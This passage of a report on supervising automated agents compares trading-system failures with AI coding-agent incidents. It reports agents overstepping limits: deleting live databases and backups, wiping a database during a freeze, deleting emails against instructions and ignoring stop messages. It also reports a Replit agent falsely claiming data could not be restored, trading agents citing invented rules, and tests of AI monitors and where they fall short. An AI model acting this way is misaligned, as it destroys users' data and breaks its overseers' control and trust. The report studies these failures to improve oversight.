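The evidence so far indicates that many experienced users no longer approve each step but still intervene, which is a narrower conclusion than either side draws. It is not yet known whether they intervene at the right moments, and the developers' shortcuts suggest that these users would miss many faults that leave no visible sign.

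To find out what share of an agent's serious mistakes users catch, someone would have to examine the turns that nobody interrupted. A company could draw a random sample of those turns, have specialists check the work without seeing the agent's own account of it, and estimate how many serious mistakes users missed. Comparing that estimate with the number users caught would give the share. Repeating the study with the same users after six months, on tasks of similar difficulty, would begin to show whether their judgement was improving with experience or getting worse.

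## Trading systems stopped too late or too early

Usage records show how often people step in, but not whether they are right to. After a large trading loss, investigators instead reconstruct a single morning minute by minute, and can say fairly exactly what people saw, when they acted and how much the delay cost.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August it lost more than $460 million because one of its order-sending programs malfunctioned for 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, the fault had existed for years.

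The program, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which, if turned on, would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on SMARS's servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and on the eighth server that switch still turned it on.

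The first warning came at about 8:01 on the morning of the failure, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the open, and nobody acted. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. The SEC argues that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the loss. That may be right, but the important messages are easier to pick out afterwards, and the SEC's order doesn't give the number of harmless ones the same people received on a normal day.

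When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff noticed a large position building in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new trades came from. Knight did have automatic shutdowns elsewhere, for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

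The technology staff then looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is normally a sensible response to a bad update. This made things worse because the previous version contained the fault, and all eight servers could now run Power Peg.

The pause rule from earlier in the report strongly favored disconnecting SMARS. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. Suppose that disconnecting the system for an hour would have cost $1 million in business, and that staff expected to need five minutes to find the fault. Disconnecting is then the better choice once the chance of a malfunction passes about 2%. An unexplained position of that size made a malfunction much more likely than that. But staff did not know the loss per minute at the time, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect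 a faulty system.

Stopping the orders did not end the loss either. SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, which left Knight with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, in 80 companies, and a $3.15 billion bet against 74 others. The two positions were nearly equal in size, but they didn't hedge each other well because Knight's own trades had moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Knight had bought at prices that its own buying had pushed up, and it could not expect to sell at those prices.

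Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept quoting prices from test data after a weekend drill. It fixed that system and added a line to a checklist. The SEC criticises the firm for guarding only against an exact repeat and not considering whether any of its systems might send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

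### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Nobody had asked for the trades at Knight, but at Citigroup's London broker on 2 May 2022, the software correctly carried out a trader's mistaken instruction. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units, which created an order to sell $444 billion. The times come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks.

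| Time | What happened | What someone could see |
|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order | A value of −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the warnings and confirms | A list of 711 warnings, then a total of about $196 billion |
| 08:56:40 | An algorithm starts to sell | 284 alerts about unusually large orders, on the monitoring desk's screen |
| 09:07 | The trader opens a separate risk screen | A bet against shares of $800 million and growing, instead of a holding of $1.075 billion |
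| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels, after several attempts | |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the first | 8 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, because a filter had removed the rest |

The trader checked the order's value, but a data feed was down, so the system had replaced the missing price with −1. At that price, 58 million units gave the expected number. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

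The 711 warnings appeared in one box that showed 18 at a time, so reading them all meant scrolling through 40 screenfuls. The trader could override every dismissible warning without scrolling. One warning concerned the size of the whole order, but because of the missing data it said only that the value could not be found. The display was only partly to blame, since the final confirmation box showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended one and the trader clicked "OK".

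Two groups were supposed to catch what the trader missed. The team that normally watched internal orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it usually looked after outside clients. As share prices fell, that desk answered clients' questions about the fall, called other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. It had 284 alerts about its own firm's orders but did not connect them to the fall. The desk had also missed an alert about a rejected sale in May 2018 until an auction had closed, which cost the firm $2.7 million. According to the PRA, the monitoring tool at that time did not rank alerts by size, so the desk dealt with them in sequence.

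The trader caught the error on a screen that calculated the firm's risk from a different source, because the screen did not match what the trader expected. The 711 warnings had shown only that orders were large. The trader then needed three and a half minutes and several attempts to cancel, although under ESMA's guidance on kill functions a single decision should be enough.

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. The damage could have been far greater, but hard limits had already removed $248 billion of the order, the algorithm spread the rest over the whole day, and automatic controls suspended another $163 billion while the algorithm was trading. Because of these protections, the trader had a quarter of an hour to notice the error.

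A limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped all the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. The firm also had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020 staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. The volatility passed, but nobody reviewed the setting for two years. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only 8 orders. Citigroup returned the setting to 5% four days later.

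The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total. They wrote their notices to justify the fines, so the notices give more space to failed controls than to working ones. The PRA does record that Citigroup had corrected most of the weaknesses its own auditors found before June 2022.

### Selling before the rebound in August 2007

Both of those firms should plainly have stopped sooner. The quantitative share funds that lost heavily in the week of 6 August 2007 had a harder decision, because their software was working. They bought shares that their models rated cheap and bet against those rated expensive, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. The S&P 500 ended that week slightly higher, but several of these funds suffered the worst losses in their history.

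Funds don't publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used prices to simulate the kind of portfolios these funds were likely to hold and looked for times when those portfolios lost money together. They found a wave of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the open until 1:00 p.m. Their explanation is that funds had been reducing their borrowing since July, and that from 8 August firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell also pulled back.

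Because the funds had borrowed money, selling by some forced others to sell. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own capital and is allowed positions worth eight times that, with $400 million in shares it owns and $400 million in bets against others. If it loses $25 million, its capital falls to $75 million and its limit to $600 million. It has to close a quarter of its positions, whatever it thinks of them, and those trades push prices further against every fund with the same positions.

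In an early version of the paper, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losers and bets against its winners. With positions at eight times capital, it lost about 5% on Tuesday, 11% on Wednesday and 11% on Thursday, then gained 24% on Friday. Applied to the $100 million fund, these results show what the decision on Thursday evening was worth, before trading costs:

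| Choice on Thursday evening | Capital after the actual Friday | Capital if Friday had repeated Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Keep positions at eight times capital | $93 million | $66 million |
| Cut to four times capital | $84 million | $71 million |
| Close everything | $75 million | $75 million |

A fund that closed its positions on Thursday turned a temporary 7% loss into a permanent 25% loss. It sold at prices that were low because others were selling, and it missed the recovery once that selling eased.

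A supervisor who knew that Friday would bring one of these two outcomes should have held on unless she thought the bad one at least twice as likely as the good one. But nobody could have written that table on Thursday, because a fund could see its own losses but not the other funds' orders. Three days of losses look the same whether they come from a crowd of sellers or from a strategy that no longer works because competitors have copied it. The right-hand column also understates the danger, because after a few more days like Thursday, the fund's lenders might have closed it down, and a later rebound would not have helped.

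Historical data was little use either. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution, even one such day should not occur in the lifetime of the universe, so his remark is better evidence that the risk model was wrong than that the firm was extraordinarily unlucky. The strategies were in conditions they weren't built for, which is one of the three reasons to stop.

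Cutting positions early would have been better than holding them or closing them late. A fund that reduced its borrowing after the unusual 45 minutes on 1 August would have had smaller losses and no forced sales. But those minutes stand out mainly because researchers knew what came next. Khandani and Lo also estimate that funds kept unwinding such portfolios after the rebound, until the end of 2007. Because their portfolios are simulated, they show that a fund of this type would have gained by waiting until Friday, but they don't show how many real funds sold on Thursday.

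### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. During this flash crash, one exchange paused trading in a market for five seconds, which seems to have helped.

The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the regulators of American futures and securities markets, traces the worst of the fall to one large sale. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while a comparable earlier sale by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

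The algorithm sold more as trading volume rose, but heavy trading that day did not mean the market could absorb more. High-frequency firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under a rule to sell 9% of volume, those trades would lead to the sale of about 2,400 more contracts.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software detected that the next trades could set off a chain of further price falls, and paused trading in the E-Mini. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price steadied and then began to rise. The fund's algorithm kept selling for about six more minutes during the recovery.

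Five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose anything, but it was long enough to interrupt trading programs that had been reacting to one another's latest trades. The halt also let buyers place orders before the next sale went through. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that its safeguards "operated as designed" and were effective. It had an interest in saying so, and one recovery after one pause can't prove that the price would otherwise have kept falling. The regulators' account of the cause is also open to dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures that day, and the regulators' 2010 report did not mention him.

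Individual shares fared worse. As prices fell, many trading firms' own systems paused automatically so that staff could assess the situation. According to the CFTC and SEC, those staff had to judge whether the prices they saw were real or a data error, how much risk they already carried, and whether exchanges might later cancel trades. If an exchange cancelled only one side, a firm that had bought a share and resold it could be left with the other. Some firms resumed with smaller or more cautious orders, and others withdrew altogether.

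Each of these pauses was reasonable for the firm that made it, but together they stopped most of the buyers and fewer of the sellers, whereas the futures pause stopped both at the same moment. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values minutes earlier, and some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled those trades that evening, a remedy that almost no other case in this section had.

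### Retuning and then closing Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, had months rather than minutes to intervene. From 2018 its Zillow Offers business bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them. Its offers depended on software that forecast what a home would sell for three to six months later. People inspected the homes and handled the sales, so the process was slower and less automatic than any trading system above.

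In 2021 American house prices first rose faster than Zillow had forecast, and then their growth began to slow. According to press reports from the time, managers raised offers during the year because the company was buying fewer homes than planned. Purchases then rose from about 3,800 homes in the second quarter to about 9,700 in the third, when Zillow sold only about 3,000. On 18 October the company stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, and blamed a backlog of repairs and a shortage of workers. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff.

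In its results that day, Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million on homes it would buy in the fourth quarter, most of them under contracts it had already signed. The October pause was like pausing a trading strategy with orders still at the exchange, except that Zillow could not simply cancel its contracts.

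Zillow told shareholders that it had considered treating 2021 as a freak year, adjusting its models and carrying on. It decided against this because it expected further surprises, and because the business would need to be much larger to pay for itself.

Suppose a company holds 10,000 homes worth $350,000 each, or $3.5 billion in all. If it misjudges each home by 10%, too high as often as too low and for unrelated reasons, most of the errors cancel out and the typical error on the total is about $3.5 million. If it misjudges the whole housing market by 5%, the errors all go in the same direction and add up to $175 million. Retuning can reduce the errors on individual homes, because every sale adds data about what a garage or a new kitchen is worth. It does much less for the market-wide error, because each season adds only one observation of how the market turned.

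Zillow also got its sales results too late to use them in adjusting its pricing. A home bought in June might not sell until October, so Zillow could buy thousands more at the new settings before learning whether they were right. Buying fewer homes until the first ones had sold would have limited the possible losses, just as cutting a trading strategy to a tenth of its size lets a firm keep testing it with less money at risk. Instead, Zillow grew fastest just after it had changed its pricing.

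It is harder to tell whether Zillow then stopped too early. House prices kept rising into the middle of 2022, and Zillow sold its remaining homes on better terms than it had feared. Its rival Opendoor carried on, made a small profit in early 2022, and lost $928 million in the third quarter of that year after mortgage rates had risen sharply. The two companies differed in many ways, so Opendoor's results are only a rough guide to what Zillow avoided. Still, they suggest that the good months after the closure are weak evidence that Zillow stopped too early.

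### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Reason to stop | Warning available | What a stop could still save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Malfunction | 97 emails before the open, then a huge unexplained position | Further orders, but not the trades already made |
| Citigroup | Mistaken instruction, carried out correctly | 711 warnings, 284 alerts and a confirmation box | More than 99% of the order |
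| August 2007 | Conditions the strategies weren't built for | A strange 45 minutes five days earlier | Further losses, at the price of missing the rebound |
| Flash crash | A selling spiral across many firms | Rapid price falls, with no visible cause | Most of the value, since prices recovered and exchanges cancelled the worst trades |
| Zillow Offers | Forecasts that no longer held | Slow sales and rising stock | New contracts, but not those already signed |

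Citigroup's error doesn't fit neatly under any of the three reasons to stop. The algorithm worked and market conditions were ordinary, yet waiting was as pointless as it is in a malfunction. The test for a supervisor is probably whether someone can say what the agent was supposed to do. At Knight and Citigroup, anyone who compared the trades with the customers' requests would have seen at once that they didn't match. A fund in August 2007 could not make such a comparison, because every trade was one its strategy was meant to make.

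The two brokers' failures are therefore a much stronger argument for hard limits than for closer monitoring. Knight and Citigroup already had people watching, and those people received more warnings than they could use. A limit on the firm's total position at Knight, or on the basket at Citigroup, would not have depended on anyone noticing the problem. The same kind of limit would have had a drawback in August 2007, when funds with rules that cut positions after a set loss would have sold near the bottom.

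Adjusting their systems also worked badly for these firms. Knight's rollback spread the fault, Citigroup's looser limit outlasted the pandemic that justified it, and Zillow raised its offers and bought more of the homes it lost money on. The sample is biased, however, because a firm whose adjustment succeeded would not be on the list. In all three failures, the firm could not tell, or did not check, whether the change had worked before a great deal of money depended on it.

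### The stops that leave no record

The same bias affects everything in this section, because regulators rarely investigate, and when they do it is after large losses. The Knight case was the SEC's first under the market access rule. The Citigroup fine was the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a London barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA on the case. If a supervisor at another firm switched off a faulty program after 30 seconds and lost $5,000, regulators would have had no reason to investigate.

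Suppose a hundred trading programs malfunction in a year and supervisors stop 97 of them within a minute. The public record will consist of the other three, and a reader would conclude that supervisors always react too late. If supervisors had stopped only 20 in time, the record would be longer but would still contain only late stops. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often supervisors act too late, though they can show how it happens.

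Citigroup's New York desk, for example, had used a limit on whole baskets for nine years by the time of the London error. The regulators' notices do not report how many mistakes of that size the limit had blocked, if any, because they focus on the London desk, which had no such limit. Knowing the number would help a firm decide how much a basket limit is worth.

Needless stops are even harder to find than timely ones. When a firm pauses a sound strategy, its accounts don't show the profits it would have made. The losses of August 2007 are an exception only because prices rebounded within a day and two researchers simulated the portfolios. A supervisor who abandoned a good strategy in a quiet month and never looked at it again would not know that she had made a mistake.

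Aviation has dealt with part of this problem through a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, in which American pilots and air traffic controllers report incidents that ended safely. A similar scheme for trading would need firms to report every use of a kill function, including false alarms, with the time of the first warning and an estimate of what would have happened if the trading system had kept running.

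## When an agent lacks context its supervisor has

Citigroup's trader knew the order should be worth $58 million, but the algorithm's instructions did not include that figure, so it kept selling. Missing context also appears to be a common reason people interrupt coding agents, according to Anthropic's usage records.

An agent can lack context because a fact was never in its data, nobody told it what the task was for, it lost or ignored an instruction, or its information was out of date. The remedy depends on the cause. Even a well-written mandate, for example, can't include news of events that happen after the supervisor writes it.

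### A fact outside the agent's data

At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The report was false, and hackers had posted it after taking over the account. According to press reports at the time, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 145 points, or 1%, in roughly two minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered within a few more minutes, after the AP announced the hack.

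Many observers blamed programs that trade on news, but people sold too, and it is unclear how much of the fall software caused. A program that read the tweet had a trusted source, a clear meaning and falling prices that seemed to confirm the story. But the prices were not independent evidence, because they fell when others read the same tweet. Neither the tweet nor the prices showed the facts that mattered: reporters at the White House had heard no explosion, and the AP's own newswire carried no such story.

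A supervisor would have known this only by checking, and she had about two minutes to do so. A program that sold $10 million of shares near the low and bought them back after the recovery lost nearly $100,000. The hypothetical trading firm could make its news trader wait for a second source, but the trader would then be late on every true story as well, which might cost the firm most of its profit. As a compromise, the firm could let it trade a small amount on one source and the rest once a second source confirms the story.

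### A purpose nobody stated

Suppose the pension fund wants its shares by Friday's close because the stock is joining an index the fund tracks. The fund's manager tells the supervisor this by phone, but the client buyer's mandate is only to buy the block as cheaply as possible. If the price jumps on Thursday, the client buyer may wait for it to fall and end the week with part of the order unfilled, even though it has broken no limit and its average price looks excellent.

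Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe a similar gap in a research task. The plan required OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to measure a model's accuracy and its recall (the share of relevant cases it finds), but did not specify which mattered more. Codex did not ask about this on its own. When the researchers added a tool that made it review the plan for such gaps, Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy.

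A supervisor can also leave the limits of a task unstated. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent was reportedly working on a test copy of a company's systems. Its instructions did not confine it to the copy, and it deleted the company's live database and backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

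### An instruction lost or ignored during a long task

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin spent several days building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X and later press coverage, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

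Nobody stopped the deletion because Lemkin found out only after the data was gone. The agent told him he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and it worked. The agent also generated the explanation that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence of the cause because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for any action. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

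In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar experience with OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer. By her account on X, she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the software condensed the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited working memory, and Yue believes her instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting emails. She messaged it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the program.

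Yue's weeks of successful testing could not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only when the task was long enough for the software to condense the conversation. Her emergency stop also depended on the agent, unlike a trading firm's kill function, because she sent it as another message in the same conversation.

Both accounts come mainly from the users, and neither shows exactly what was in the model's context when it acted. The Replit agent may have lost the freeze instruction, or it may have still had it and ignored it. Repeating an instruction helps an agent that has lost it but may not help one that ignores it.

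### Old information treated as current

The news trader bought airline shares on a year-old headline that, unlike the AP tweet, had once been true. In the planning tasks in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent might have a record that a vehicle must return by 11:40, while the dispatcher knows that today it must return by 10:00. The agent would have a reason to ask if the return time were missing, but not if it finds 11:40 in the record.

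Even a check can use old information. In another case that Sun and colleagues describe, tests of a connection to an outside service passed because the software reused a saved response instead of contacting the service.

Giving an agent more memory does not necessarily help. Barton and colleagues, who ran the DX Terminal Pro trading experiment, report that feeding agents older text that seemed relevant often made them more likely to invent things, because prices, settings and owners' strategies had since changed. The researchers kept the agents' memory short and recent, and labelled each item with its source. Dating every item would also let software reject old ones without relying on the model to identify them. For the news trader, the date has to be that of the original story.

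### How the wording of a mandate changes behaviour

Before DX Terminal Pro opened to the public, its developers revised the agents' standard instructions 24 times in about three weeks. They replayed 3,000 saved market situations, ran groups of about 2,000 agents in a test market, and then used another language model to classify the agents' written reasoning.

Agents cited the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" in 3% of their reasoning when it was in the eighth paragraph of the text, and in 74% when the next version put it in the first paragraph. Barton and colleagues attribute the rise to the move. The new version also added numerical guidance on how often to trade, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

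Too much attention to fees could be a problem. At one stage, fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. The developers cut this to below 10% by presenting the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%, which made the fee look small.

Agents also justified 57% of their sales with rules they had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The developer, DXRG, removed wording that sounded like law, told agents to treat earlier decisions as context rather than precedent, and banned invented thresholds and named rules. The share fell to 3%. DXRG made these changes together, as a "compound intervention", so the result doesn't show which of them worked. The measure also covers only what agents wrote, and an agent told not to name rules might stop naming them but sell for the same reasons as before.

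Other tests showed agents misreading emphasis and numbers:

- Agents treated rough guidance on how often to do nothing as a target. Those on the highest activity setting then traded on 8.3% of their turns, less than those on the middle setting (10.7%).
- An instruction to allocate "up to 33%" to a token led some agents to hold equal shares and keep trading to restore them.
- When an owner's urgent instructions came after general advice about pace, the general advice still blocked trading in 68.6% of the decisions to do nothing.
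- Holders of a token that the game was about to eliminate would receive compensation, but the instructions put the price crash first. Agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours.

A mandate can contain every necessary fact and still fail. A supervisor should put an exception before the rule it overrides, say whether each number is a limit or a rough guide, and put costs next to the gains they should be weighed against. If the news trader must ignore old stories, that instruction belongs near the top. The supervisor should also rerun the agent on saved situations after every edit, even one that only moves a paragraph.

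The developer ran these tests itself, and the effects may differ in size for other models. A newer model may be less sensitive to the order of its instructions, and replaying a few hundred saved headlines is an inexpensive way to check.

### Whether agents ask when instructions are incomplete

An agent that recognises it lacks context can ask for it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real reports of software problems and had a language model remove much of the detail. Coding agents then worked from the full report, the shortened report alone, or the shortened report with access to a simulated user who had the full one. When required to ask questions, agents solved up to 74% more problems than when they could not ask. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports.

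In a separate test, agents received either a full or a shortened report and could decide for themselves whether to ask. The wording of the invitation ranged from neutral to a strong statement that questions were critical to success:

| Model | Did not ask when it should have: neutral wording | Asked needlessly: neutral wording | Did not ask when it should have: strong wording | Asked needlessly: strong wording |
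|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When strongly urged to ask questions, Llama missed only 6% of the incomplete reports, but it did so by asking about nearly everything. DeepSeek asked less often when urged to ask questions. A supervisor therefore can't assume that adding "ask if anything is unclear" to a mandate will have the intended effect without testing it on the model she uses.

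These models are old, but newer ones also vary in how often they ask questions. In 100 sessions per model on office tasks with missing information, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work. Waiting that long is harmless when the agent is drafting a report, but not if it has already deleted files. *CONTRA* (2026), which tests a rival method on newer models including GPT-5.5, also reports that agents left to decide for themselves when to ask often fail to ask necessary questions.

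One remedy is to have a separate agent look for missing information. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened problem reports. This setup solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% when a single agent both looked for gaps and solved the problems. According to a blog post about the study, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), the same model solved 54.8% without asking questions and 70.4% with full reports. The setup with a separate agent therefore recovered about 94% of the loss from shortening the reports, and the single agent about 41%.

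The blog post also reports that the two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, about three each time. At that rate, a supervisor with eight coding agents, each doing ten such tasks a day, would face about 170 questions daily. Agents that ask good questions make fewer mistakes but take up more of her time, so the fan-out problem returns.

Both studies used simulated users, who answer more helpfully than people do. A human supervisor may know the relevant fact and not think to mention it. Tang and colleagues compared people with simulated users in their planning benchmark, Ask2Decide, in which 19 people played someone who knew facts missing from the agent's records. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the replies from an ordinary simulated user.

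In one benchmark, 58% to 98% of the first plans from four leading models were impossible to carry out when some facts were missing, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts at the start. By asking questions, the models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of those that made no difference, so they were only slightly better at finding what mattered. The benchmark is deliberately difficult because the person may not answer a general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?", though at work that might be the most useful question an agent could ask.

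### Choosing a remedy

More detailed instructions help most when they name the exact target the agent should act on. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of coding tool and model on 69 kinds of maintenance task, each with 32 versions of the instructions, and let the agents act without approval. When an agent acted, it acted on the wrong target or did more than it should have in 56% to 68% of cases, depending on the combination. The share of actions that were correct and stayed within bounds fell from 68% when the instructions named the target exactly to 9% when they described it most vaguely. Making the user's intention vaguer reduced that share only from 51% to 29%.

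"Delete the branch called test-42" is a much safer instruction than "delete the old branch", even if the second comes with a long explanation of why the branch has to go. But nearly a third of actions still went wrong when the target was clear. And no one can write down every relevant fact. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, for example, left out an obvious security requirement.

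*Questions from the agent* work when the agent can tell that something is missing, such as an unnamed target or an unstated priority. They are much less useful when a headline is false, an old record looks current or an instruction has dropped out of the agent's memory, because the agent then has no reason to ask.

*Scheduled human checks* can catch these failures because the supervisor applies what she knows whether or not the agent asks. After each long stretch of work, she could compare the agent's current instructions with the original mandate and check the dates of the data it relies on. But the schedule has to match the agent's speed. If an assistant deletes one email a second, a check every 15 minutes may come after 900 deletions, so one check before the first deletion would be more useful than dozens afterwards.

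People can stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of requests, though most of those actions may have been fine. DXRG proposes that each approval should cover one exact action, show the approver the relevant data and expire after a set time, so that an agent can't use a morning approval for a different trade in the afternoon.

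*Hard limits* are the only one of these remedies that works when neither the agent nor the supervisor notices a problem. If Yue's assistant had been able to read and label emails but not delete them, it would have done little harm when it lost her instruction. An agent's own caution is a poor substitute for such limits. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents acted barely less often when a mistake would be irreversible and spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) than when it would stay contained (65.5%). The models were mostly small, and larger ones may be more careful, but a firm can enforce a limit without knowing whether they are.

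However, a limit doesn't give the agent the missing fact, so for irreversible actions, a firm should start with hard limits and then use the other remedies to reduce mistakes within them. For a draft or prototype that someone will review anyway, letting the agent guess may take less work than answering its questions.

### When the agent knows something the supervisor doesn't

Sometimes the supervisor lacks context that the agent has. Suppose the bond market maker's strategy suddenly bids much less for one company's bond. Her screen shows only that the bond last traded at 100 and that the strategy has stopped winning business. Unlike her, the strategy has received prices for the company's other bonds, which have just fallen by 3%. If she retunes it to bid close to 100 again, clients will sell to it, and the firm will lose about €30,000 on every €1 million of bonds it buys.

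Before overriding the strategy, she should look at the data it acted on as well as the result. An agent's explanation may help her find the data, but she should check the facts at their source. Lemkin got his database back because he did not accept the Replit agent's claim that it was gone.

An agent that fills a gap with an assumption creates a harder version of this problem, because the supervisor may not know that there was a choice. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether an AI monitor can find such choices and report them. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

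| What the monitor had to find | Best score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in a program that the task document no longer mentioned, because the researchers had deleted the requirement | 0.56 |
| Changes that contradicted the task document although all existing tests passed | 0.73 |
| The decision that a real user was about to object to, from the record of the session up to that point | 0.52 |

The scores measure different things, so they don't show which task is hardest. The first combines the share of omissions the monitor found with the share of its findings that were correct, while the other two rate how well its description matched the right answer. Other language models did much of the scoring. The test covered eight models, and the best results came with a tool that groups the evidence by what the program or agent did. In the real sessions, the tool raised the top score only from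 0.51 to 0.52.

Long records made the task harder. Without the tool, three of the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. Monitors would be most valuable on long tasks, which people find hardest to follow.

Monitors would probably perform worse at work than they did on the real sessions, because each of those sessions contained a decision that the user later noticed and disliked. Users never object to many hidden assumptions because nobody discovers them. To include those, researchers would need specialists to review complete sessions and list every choice the user should have been told about.

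A monitor with scores like these could still be useful as an extra check, but a supervisor shouldn't conclude that the agent assumed nothing just because the monitor flagged nothing. She could also require the agent to list its assumptions before it takes an irreversible step. The client buyer might list the assumption that the order has no deadline, and a supervisor who had spoken to the pension fund's manager would see at once that this was wrong.

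## How supervising agents changes jobs

A trader who bought the pension fund's shares by hand would have known about the Friday deadline, because she would have taken the order herself. Once the client buyer does the buying, someone has to pass such facts on to it, and the rest of the job changes too:

| Part of the job | Trader who buys the shares herself | Supervisor of the client buyer |
|---|---|---|
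| Taking the order | Hears the client's reasons and keeps them in mind | Turns them into limits, a deadline and written instructions |
| Buying | Decides the size and timing of each purchase | Does none of it unless the software stops |
| Checking | Notices her own mistakes as she works | Compares the software's purchases with the order |
| Handling exceptions | Adjusts as she goes | Decides whether to retune, pause or take over |
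| Explaining the result | Remembers why she waited at noon | Works out from the records why the software waited |

### From doing the work to checking it

Some trading desks went through this change long before language-model agents existed. According to press reports in 2017, Goldman Sachs's New York desk for American shares had gone from 600 traders in 2000 to two, with 200 engineers supporting the software that had taken over. These figures cover one desk and don't show where the other traders went. The sociologists Christian Borch and Ann-Christina Lange interviewed high-frequency traders in the 2010s and found that the traders had to discipline themselves not to interfere with their algorithms.

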